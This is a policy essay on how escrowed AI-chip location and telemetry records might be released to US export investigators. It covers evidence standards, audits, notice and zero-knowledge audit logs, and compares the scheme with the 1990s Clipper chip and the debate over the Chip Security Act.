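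The amount of evidence BIS needs should depend on which records it wants to see. For a chip's latest location, specific facts such as an informant's list of serial numbers seem enough. Probable cause, the standard for a wiretap, would often be too strict at that stage, because investigators would need the location records to establish it. Customer names and detailed telemetry reveal far more, so requiring a court order based on probable cause is reasonable for those. A single low standard for all records would be simpler to administer, but it would let an investigator use a weak tip about a chip's location to obtain a company's training schedule.

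Somebody also has to judge whether the evidence is good enough:

| Who decides | For | Against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BIS, by certifying its own request | Takes minutes | Nobody outside BIS tests the claim |
| The holders | They already have to act, and can refuse | They may lack legal training, or have their own interest in the case |
| A judge or independent panel | Tests the evidence before anyone sees a record | Takes longer, and usually hears only from BIS |

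Independent review is worth a delay of a day or two in most cases, since the records will not change in the meantime. Occasionally the delay is too long, for example when an informant reports that chips are about to leave on a cargo flight. The holders could then release location records immediately, provided that a judge reviews the request within 48 hours and BIS deletes the records if the judge rejects it. Officers might be tempted to call ordinary requests emergencies. Limiting the fast procedure to location records and publishing how often BIS uses it would reduce that temptation.

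Whoever approves a request should digitally sign the order and send the order itself to the holders. The holders could verify the signature in a fraction of a second, so they would not need to rely on a certification to save time. A valid signature proves that the judge approved the order, but not that BIS told the judge the truth.

A release can also begin without a request. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that the Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users. Such a notice need only give the chips' serial numbers and the reason for suspicion. If Nvidia could attach any records it liked, it could bypass the escrow holders.

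### Standing audits and single requests

A case-by-case order requires a reason, specifies the chips and period it covers, and expires. A standing audit right lets an agency inspect records at any time, even if it suspects no one. The Chip Security Act mostly follows the audit model, since its checks would apply to exporters under no suspicion.

There is a good case for audits because successful smugglers produce few tips, so an agency that waits for one will miss them. Audits also have to be unpredictable. Rehman objects that the bill's "periodic" inspections could follow a timetable, which would let a dishonest operator move the evidence before inspectors arrived. Requiring new grounds for suspicion before every visit would make random checks impossible.

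But escrow adds little protection if BIS has an unlimited right to audit. If BIS may read every location check, the holders will have to approve releases automatically, 7.3 million a year for the Singapore company alone, and BIS will soon have its own readable copy of the records that a thief could steal. The arrangement would be ordinary reporting with a more complicated procedure, and it would be more honest to call it reporting and spend the money on protecting BIS's database.

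A limited audit right avoids this. BIS could check 300 chips each quarter, and if 200 chips were missing, the sample would usually include at least one of them. BIS would see 1,200 location checks a year, or about 1 in 6,000 of all location checks. A public random draw would choose the chips, so BIS could not use an audit to watch a particular customer. It would need a specific reason to look at anything else.

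The limit has to apply to the number of records released rather than the number of requests. A single order for "all chips at the Malaysian site" gives BIS records for 12,000 chips, far more than the 500 covered by 50 orders for ten chips each.

### Notice, deletion and penalties

Telling the operator about a release is the easiest way to catch mistakes. The operator may be able to show that it sold the chips in April with a licence, or that BIS copied a serial number wrongly. The case for secrecy is that a smuggler who learns of the investigation can warn the buyer or move more chips. But an operator cannot change encrypted records or commitments it has already lodged, so early notice does less harm here than in a search for documents in the operator's own files.

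A reasonable rule is to notify the operator immediately unless the judge orders a delay, with a limit of perhaps 60 days. Frankle and colleagues describe the complaint of Stephen Smith, a US magistrate judge, that courts often forget to unseal secret surveillance orders, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent. If the holders send the notice automatically when the delay ends, unless they receive a new order, BIS has to act to keep the secret, and the operator is still notified if BIS forgets.

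Each order needs to limit the dates the records cover as well as the length of the investigation. Clipper limited only the length of the investigation. An order for chip records could cover only August, for example. BIS should then delete any irrelevant records, perhaps within 90 days. If it brings charges, it also has to keep the records that help the defence. Because BIS could keep a copy, releasing fewer records is safer than relying on deletion.

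Penalties give people a reason to follow these rules. Criminal penalties for submitting false certifications would deter a dishonest officer. A right to damages would help an operator harmed by a careless release, although it might also make holders slow to approve valid requests. Foreign operators need that right stated explicitly, because suing another country's government is difficult. Excluding improperly obtained evidence is a harsher remedy that gives defendants a strong motive to look for violations, but it could let a smuggler go free because a clerk typed the wrong date. Courts could exclude evidence when officials broke the rules deliberately or recklessly, and award damages for ordinary mistakes.

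All of these rules should be in a statute. A statute is slower to correct than an agency's procedures, but a government would have to weaken it in public. The auditor should also come from outside BIS and the holders, and should receive the logs directly from each of them.

### Proofs about secret orders

Secret orders are hard for outsiders to audit. In 2016 Google received 27,850 requests for user data from American law enforcement, and the public knows this only because Google chose to publish it. Frankle and colleagues designed a system that would let anyone check that a request for data matched a court order, without revealing either of them:

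1. The judge posts a commitment to the secret order on a public log that nobody can edit, along with the date when the secrecy ends.
2. The police post a commitment to the request they send to the company, and a zero-knowledge proof that it matches the order.
3. The company posts a commitment to the data it hands over, and a proof that the data match the request.
4. When the secrecy ends, anyone can ask the court to reveal the order and check it against the commitment.

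The courts could also compute totals jointly and publish them. In tests, the main computation for a total across 1,000 judges took less than 20 seconds. A proof took up to a couple of minutes to make and well under a second to check. These results are encouraging, but the tests used random data on a single computer. MIT News reported in 2018 that the group was exploring a prototype with federal judges.

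In a chip scheme, the order might contain a list of serial numbers. BIS would prove that it had requested the same list, and the holders would prove that they had released only the records for those chips. An officer who added 100 chips to an approved request could not produce a valid proof.

Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics cannot show that the log is complete. If BIS and enough holders agreed to release records without posting anything, outsiders would see nothing wrong. The system also relies on judges to post their orders honestly. It proves that a request matched an order, but not that the order was justified. In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park address the related problem of secret laws. Proof of compliance with a secret rule would have done little to reassure Clipper users, since they could not have judged whether the rule was acceptable.

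A new entry on the log could also alarm a smuggler who had shipped chips the week before, especially if the scheme covered only a few operators. Frankle and colleagues' method lets the police prove that a request matches one of many orders without revealing which, and they tested it with groups of 100 to 1,000 orders. A chip scheme with 40 orders a year would take two and a half years to accumulate 100. It might have to publish its entries in quarterly batches instead, which would delay any public check.

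### A request about 512 chips

Suppose that in September an informant gives BIS the serial numbers of 512 chips that supposedly left the Singapore company's Malaysian site in August. The company's registry still lists them there. BIS could ask for three different things:

| Release | What BIS receives | Advantage | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole archive for a year | 7.3 million location checks, about 210 billion telemetry values and the records of about 40 customers | May reveal missing chips that the informant did not list | Exposes every customer, and almost all of it is irrelevant |
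| 512 records | The latest location check for each listed chip | BIS can examine the evidence itself | Reveals details about chips that never moved |
| 512 yes-or-no answers | Whether each listed chip passed its latest check | Reveals the least | BIS has to trust the calculation, and cannot see why a chip failed |

Because the records cannot show whether a chip has been smuggled, BIS has to ask a more exact question, such as whether the chip gave a valid signed reply to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur on 7 September in under 10 milliseconds. A reply that fast would mean the chip was not in China. The holders can compute the answer together without opening the records.

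Some chips that haven't been moved will fail a location check because they are broken or disconnected. If 2 per cent fail on a typical day, a false tip about 512 chips would still produce about 10 "no" answers. BIS could then ask for those 10 chips' location checks for August, a total of 310 records. If the tip were true and all 512 chips had gone, BIS would get 512 "no" answers and could justify asking for all 15,872 of their August checks. If BIS had asked for all the August checks at the start, it would have received 15,872 records even if the tip was false.

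BIS should also open some of the records behind the "yes" answers, in case the calculation was wrong. If 5 per cent of those answers were false, opening 60 records at random would give BIS about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. For the false tip, this brings the total to 370 records.

Yes-or-no answers still need a limit. BIS could ask about all 20,000 chips, learn which site each one was at, and so reconstruct much of the registry. The holders should count answers as well as records, and this order should allow 512.

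Under the rules suggested above, a judge would sign an order containing the list, the question and a limit on follow-up records. The holders would check the signature and answer, probably within two days. The company would receive notice no later than 60 days afterwards unless the judge extended the delay.

Releasing the whole archive would be hard to justify even if all 512 chips were missing. The case for a wider release would be stronger if all 512 answers were "yes" and an inspection then found empty racks, because that would cast doubt on all the company's location records. BIS would then have grounds to examine the other 19,488 chips, but still not the customers' telemetry.

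### Signs that the release process has failed

If a year passes without refusals, BIS may have prepared its requests well, or the judge may approve anything. An auditor can find out which by submitting faulty test requests, for example with an expired order or a list that includes extra chips. If reviewers caught half of such faults, ten faulty requests would all get through only about 1 time in 1,000. So if all ten do get through, the reviewers are probably catching far fewer than half. Harris said that tests of Clipper would simulate the full request and release process, but a simulation with correct paperwork would not have tested whether the agents could refuse a request.

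An auditor who counts only requests can miss growth in the number of chips BIS examines. BIS might make 40 requests in each of two years, but if the average request grows from 500 chips to 5,000, the number of chips examined rises from 20,000 to 200,000. This could reflect a larger industry or more smuggling, so the auditor should compare the number examined with the number of chips in the scheme and the number of requests that led to a finding. A rising share of emergency requests is more worrying, because nobody reviews those before the records are released.

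Missing logs are the most serious warning sign. BIS, the judge and each holder should keep separate numbered logs so that the auditor can compare them. If the judge approved 40 requests but the holders recorded 41 releases, somebody has to explain the extra one before the holders release anything else. The same rule applies to gaps in the numbering, even if every remaining entry looks correct.

The auditor should also ask operators which release notices they have received. If the logs list 40 releases but no operator reports receiving a notice, either the judge keeps extending the secrecy or the holders have stopped sending notices.

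## Getting vendors, operators and foreign buyers to accept the scheme

Clipper's rules for releasing keys hardly mattered, because so few people bought a Clipper telephone. A scheme for chip records also depends on chipmakers supporting it, data centres running it and foreign governments allowing it. Any of them can refuse, or join and do as little as possible.

### What commenters disliked about Clipper

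The draft Clipper standard of July 1993 drew 320 comments, from 22 government bodies, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals. Nearly all the industry organisations and individuals opposed it. NIST counted who raised each objection:

| Objection | Industry organisations | Individuals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST had not explained how the escrow would work | 19 | 213 |
| The algorithm was secret | 15 | 193 |
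| The system threatened individual rights, or the government could not be an independent escrow agent | 10 | 199 |
| The government had not yet settled its encryption policy | 8 | 181 |
| The standard might lead to a ban on other encryption | 5 | 200 |
| No user had asked for it | 4 | 17 |
| Equipment or the key database would cost too much | 2 | 9 |
| Other countries would not accept a secret algorithm | 2 | 7 |
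| Criminals were unlikely to use it | 1 | 20 |

The numbers for individuals call for some caution because the first five rows largely reflect one campaign. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, collected 225 of the comments by email, and more than 80 per cent of the responses from industry and individuals repeated its points. The industry numbers are a better guide to what companies thought. Most companies wanted to know how the escrow and the algorithm worked, and only five raised the possible ban that worried 200 individuals.

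The fear of a ban on other encryption was reasonable. If criminals avoided Clipper, a voluntary scheme would fail at its main purpose, and the government would have a strong reason to outlaw the alternatives. NIST replied that the standard was voluntary and that the administration had announced it would not propose new laws to limit encryption, but that promise did not bind later administrations.

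NIST could not make the algorithm public, because the escrow depended on its secrecy. When commenters objected to government escrow agents, NIST replied that the standard's technical benefits did not depend on who the agents were. This was true of the cipher's strength, but the commenters wanted to know whom they would have to trust.

### Why so few people bought it

In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone encryption device that used the Data Encryption Standard and had no escrow. In Blaze's recollection, the government feared criminals would use the device, persuaded AT&T to switch to Clipper, and agreed in return to buy a significant quantity. AT&T recalled the original version. No other company ever made a full Clipper product.

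The government could also bargain with export controls. American law treated encryption as a munition, so manufacturers could sell strong encryption freely at home but needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. Clipper products could be exported freely. This appealed to manufacturers but offered little to foreign customers, because two US agencies would hold the keys to their telephones. NIST's notice probably made the products even less appealing abroad, since it cited a presidential directive warning that exports of new communications technology could thwart American intelligence gathering.

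In the United States, the main obstacle was price. The devices cost more than $1,000 each and encrypted a call only if the other person had one too, while people could download strong encryption software for free. Blaze obtained a pair and found that he rarely had a telephone conversation sensitive enough to need them. The escrow agents held keys for only 17,000 chips in March 1994, so buyers, including the government, could have bought at most that many devices by then.

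The US government's next proposals still gave it access to keys but didn't require special hardware. In 1995 it offered to let companies export software with keys of up to 64 bits, instead of the usual 40, if approved private agents held copies of the keys. In 1996 it offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a new name for much the same idea. Using private agents and ordinary software addressed two of the complaints about Clipper, but foreign customers still had to accept that the US government could obtain their keys.

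Blaze calls the export rules the government's main leverage. Around 2000 the government relaxed them so that companies could sell mass-market products with strong encryption abroad without a special licence. After that, they had no commercial reason to build in key recovery for the government's benefit.

### Technical flaw, market or politics

The false LEAFs that Blaze discovered don't explain why people weren't buying Clipper. Commenters had rejected the standard in 1993, and the flaw became public only in mid-1994. It also harmed the police rather than the buyer, and a customer who cared only about privacy might even have liked the telephone better for it. The discovery did embarrass the government and, as Blaze thinks, may have hastened Clipper's end.

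Market refusal explains much more of Clipper's failure, though low sales are weaker evidence against escrow than they seem, because few people may have wanted to pay $1,000 for an encrypted telephone of any kind. A fair test would have put Clipper on sale beside AT&T's original device, but the recall prevented that. Stronger evidence is that other manufacturers didn't build Clipper into their products, even though doing so would have let them export freely.

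Political opposition probably mattered because it kept the government from making Clipper compulsory. The administration promised early on that it would not legislate, and critics watched closely for any sign that it would. Buyers therefore stayed free to refuse, and nearly all of them did. On this reading, buyers' refusal was the immediate cause of Clipper's failure, and the technical flaw mattered much less than either the refusal or the political opposition.

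### The Clipper comparison since 2025

The Clipper chip came up again in political debate in the summer of 2025, when China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over the H20. Thubron reports in *Nvidia says no backdoors, kill switches, or spyware in its chips* that the regulator cited American calls to track exported chips and said American AI experts had revealed mature tracking and remote-shutdown technology in Nvidia's products. Washington had stopped H20 sales in April, which cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in write-offs, and had only just allowed them again.

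Within about a week, David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, published the post in which he called Clipper a policy and technical failure. He assured Chinese customers that the chips contained no hidden controls and urged American politicians not to require any. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He also made two fair points about Clipper, that it had created a central weakness and that the mere existence of a backdoor had undermined users' confidence.

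However, Nvidia's post made an exception for optional software that runs with the user's knowledge and consent, which would cover a voluntary location check. Nvidia was therefore objecting to controls that the owner cannot refuse, not to all chip records. Less than sixteen months later, it told foreign cloud companies that they had to install Fleet Intelligence.

Nvidia had cited Clipper to show that its own chips were trustworthy, but Chinese state television soon used the same example to cast doubt on American chips. CGTN (2025) presented Clipper as a precedent for the Chip Security Act and claimed that the US government had wanted the chip in all electronic devices. The standard was in fact voluntary and covered communications over the telephone system.

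The Center for Cybersecurity Policy made a more detailed case against the 2025 bill. It argued that manufacturers would sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries, so an attacker who found a flaw in the location mechanism might learn where sensitive government and military systems were. If the mechanism could also disable chips, the attacker might shut those systems down. The shutdown risk depended on a study of kill switches that the 2025 bill ordered and the June 2026 version dropped. Like Nvidia, the Center wrongly described the flaw found in 1994 as a danger to users. The wiretapping at Vodafone Greece would have been much better evidence for its argument.

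*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* supports research into chip controls but treats Clipper as a warning about how governments might use them. A government that monitored AI chips could learn a great deal about companies and the public, and might gain control over what they compute. Even a well-behaved agency would attract attackers who wanted to use its powers. The paper adds that governments already have many other means of digital surveillance, so it is unclear how much chip monitoring would add to the risk.

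Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that chips that examine their own computations for malicious use would contain at least a government-required security vulnerability, and at worst a backdoor for watching all AI computing. This is a strong objection to detailed workload records if the chip itself has to inspect the work. It is a weak objection to a registry or a location check, since neither reads anyone's computations.

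Supporters of the Chip Security Act reject the nickname "Clipper Chip 2.0". *The Chip Security Act*, a rebuttal from CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to the Center for AI Safety, lists three differences from the Clipper chip. A location check needs only a software update, it cannot read what a chip is computing, and companies would run it openly and tell the government only about suspected diversion. The rebuttal also claims that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches.

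The second difference is the important one, and it is correct. The others are less certain. Software can change with every update, unlike a Clipper chip, which could not change after it left the vault. The data might not stay with the companies, because the June 2026 wording would let the Commerce Department keep its own record of each chip's location and user. The clause on kill switches, as CAIS Action Fund quotes it, only bars construing the bill as requiring one. A vendor could still install a kill switch, and a later law could require it.

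AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that advocates answer the Clipper comparison by pointing to the location functions in iPhones. But people who turn on phone tracking usually want to find their own phone, and Nvidia rejected the analogy for that reason in a post.

Clipper's mechanism only loosely resembles registries and location checks, but it is much closer to chips that inspect or control computation. The comparison is more accurate about trust, because a Malaysian data centre operator may be as wary of Nvidia and the Commerce Department as Clipper's critics were of two federal agencies.

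### Whether buyers could refuse

In 1993, people who disliked Clipper could use free encryption software instead. To avoid chip escrow, the Singapore company in the earlier example would have to find another manufacturer for its 20,000 AI chips. One possible alternative is the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, which Transformer described in September 2025 as still far behind its American rivals in quality and scale.

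Cost is also a much smaller obstacle. Suppose the landmark servers cost $12.5 million a year, the top of Avellar and Grunewald's range, and the holders cost another $16 million, as NIST expected for Clipper's escrow. Spread over a million chips, that is less than $30 per chip per year. CAIS Action Fund estimates that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion to China in 2024, which implies at least $35,000 per chip. Inspections and staff time would add to the bill, but anyone who can buy chips at that price could afford the total.

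Chinese chips could later make it easier for foreign buyers to refuse the scheme. Beijing is already pushing its own companies away from Nvidia. Antena 3's *Beijingul a interzis un cip Nvidia*, relaying a *Financial Times* report from May 2026, reports that China blocked sales of the H20 and the more powerful H200 even though Washington had approved them. It also cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that China's AI chip market will reach $67 billion in 2030, with Chinese suppliers taking 86 per cent. The forecast covers only sales inside China, but suppliers earning nearly $58 billion a year there might well have chips to sell in Malaysia too.

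Analysts disagree about whether record-keeping would drive buyers towards those chips. Ball thinks that any further chip controls will add to the incentive to build a rival supply. CAIS Action Fund replies that without tracking, the United States would have to restrict exports to whole regions, which would push buyers away faster. The answer depends on how easily buyers could get chips without the scheme. If the Singapore company could buy them freely, the scheme is a burden and some customers will leave. If it would otherwise struggle to get a licence, the scheme may keep it as a customer. Since November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, which strengthens the supporters' argument.

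Foreign buyers who lack alternatives may still distrust the scheme. Dataquest India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location, but argues that a US government mandate would create an impression of deepening American control over the technology. A government with that impression may buy the chips anyway but forbid its operators to send records abroad, or use other hardware for its most important work.

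How much China's distrust matters depends on the scheme's purpose. An export-control scheme has to work in places like Malaysia and Thailand, but it doesn't need Beijing's agreement. An international agreement to monitor large training runs, however, would be nearly worthless without China. CAIS Action Fund's assurances about American law would do little to persuade Chinese officials, who did not believe Nvidia's assurances about the H20.

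### Vendors and politicians

Chipmakers have more political influence than AT&T's telephone business did. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade bodies asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements and called for a review of whether the technology would work. Eastland reports that Nvidia, with White House support, led a lobbying effort that got a different chip bill removed from that year's defence act.

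The Chip Security Act no longer forced companies to adopt location tracking or remote shut-off when the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The bill accepted some existing business practices as security mechanisms and let the commerce secretary waive some rules that might harm American competitiveness. These concessions made the bill easier for vendors to accept, but less certain to produce useful records.

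Nvidia then changed its position. Eastland notes that an industry group Nvidia belonged to had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. By late November 2026, the company was requiring it. The Megaspeed affair and the coming Senate hearing made it harder to keep resisting, and Nvidia had already told investors to expect no revenue from China, so it probably had less to lose by annoying Beijing. If Nvidia's support depends on such pressure, it may weaken when the pressure eases, so a custody scheme should be able to keep working after a vendor loses interest.

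The politics in Washington are nearly the reverse of those in 1993, when Clipper had little support outside the government. In November 2026 sponsors from both parties were pressing for the Chip Security Act, which the administration had discussed with lawmakers but not endorsed (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). The public also has less reason to object, because the scheme would not affect their telephones. High-end data-centre AI chips made up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2023.

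The need for access is also easier to demonstrate for chips than it was for encryption. Police warned in the 1990s that encryption would protect criminals, but Blaze found that in 2010 they encountered it in 6 of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never prevented them from getting the evidence. Estimates of chip smuggling are rough, and the groups that publish them often want tighter controls, but prosecutors have brought smuggling cases. This makes a monitoring law easier to pass, but it may also tempt the law's sponsors to skip the safeguards, since no large public campaign is demanding them.

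### From optional to compulsory

Fleet Intelligence was optional for customers when Nvidia introduced it. Jacobs predicted in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it would do little against smuggling, because an operator with something to hide would decline to join. People had similarly argued that criminals would not use Clipper. A voluntary control meant to catch cheats will disappoint its sponsors and give them a reason to make it compulsory.

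Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory in stages. In November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which gives them preferred access to scarce chips. Enrolment was still voluntary for everyone else, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Nvidia announced the wider requirement at the end of the month. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for refusing, and TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) found no timetable.

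So a voluntary product did become compulsory, as 200 people had feared Clipper would, and with less public discussion. NIST had to publish a draft, read the comments and print its replies, while Nvidia only had to change its terms for customers who could hardly buy elsewhere. A contract requirement is easier to reverse than a law, and nobody goes to prison for breaking it, but an operator that depends on Nvidia for its next shipment may be little freer to refuse.

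A new scheme could reduce this fear by stating from the start what must happen before an optional part becomes compulsory, such as six months' notice and a public consultation. It could also promise that records an operator supplied for maintenance would not become evidence against it when the rules changed. If the Singapore company had installed Fleet Intelligence in June 2026 to catch faulty memory, under this promise BIS would have no claim on its telemetry from June to November. Investigators would lose some useful evidence, but other companies could try an optional tool knowing what they were agreeing to.

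### What could win trust

Publishing the design is the easiest way to win trust. That wasn't possible with Clipper, whose cipher was secret, but chip records don't depend on a secret method. A smuggler who knows how a timing check works still cannot make a signal travel faster than light or sign a reply without the chip's key. Chipmakers may reasonably keep the rest of the chip's design secret, but Nvidia could publish the software that receives and stores the records as well as the agent that collects them.

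Publication covers only the current version, so operators also need some control over updates. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that chips could reject any change to a monitoring mechanism unless several countries had agreed to it. This would stop one government from quietly adding a new form of surveillance, but it would also delay an urgent repair if one of those countries was slow or obstructive. As a compromise, Nvidia could fix security faults at once but would need approval for any update that collected new data.

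Using escrow holders outside government would answer the complaint that the government cannot be an independent escrow agent. Ball argues that companies will share sensitive information only with a body they trust not to pass it to an aggressive regulator, and that a neutral private organisation is often better placed than an agency. Operators might choose their holders from an approved list, much as the 1995 proposal let approved private companies hold keys. Holders might then compete for business by being unhelpful to investigators. If a release required three of five holders and the operator chose only two, the operator would have some say but its chosen holders could not block a release.

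The 1990s export bargain offered foreign customers almost nothing, and a scheme for chip records could easily repeat that mistake. If the Singapore company lodges good records and passes inspections, it should get something in return, such as faster export licences or a larger allocation of chips. The company could then show its own government and customers what it gained by cooperating.

Foreign governments will also want reciprocity. The Chip Security Act would not cover chips inside the United States, and Nvidia's requirement exempts American cloud companies, so Malaysia would see that only data centres outside the United States were being monitored. Putting American data centres under the same rules would provide full reciprocity and help catch smugglers who buy chips in the United States, but American companies would probably fight it. A smaller concession would be to give Malaysia's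 regulator a log of every request BIS made about chips in Malaysia, with entries about secret investigations delayed. This would take little effort, and Malaysia would no longer have to rely on BIS's word for how many requests it had made.

The statute that sets the release rules could also list the records that operators must supply, restrict the use of those records to export enforcement, and prohibit a kill switch. If the statute expired after, say, five years, Congress would have to review how the scheme had worked before renewing it.

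Even a good statute would reassure Americans more than foreigners, because Congress can amend it in the next defence bill and foreigners can't vote for Congress. A Malaysian company could ask for the same limits in its contract with Nvidia, with damages if Nvidia broke them, or its government could negotiate them with the United States. Nvidia could not promise to disobey a later American law, but it could promise to tell the company about any change that affected its records, and to let it withdraw any encrypted records it had lodged voluntarily before the change took effect.
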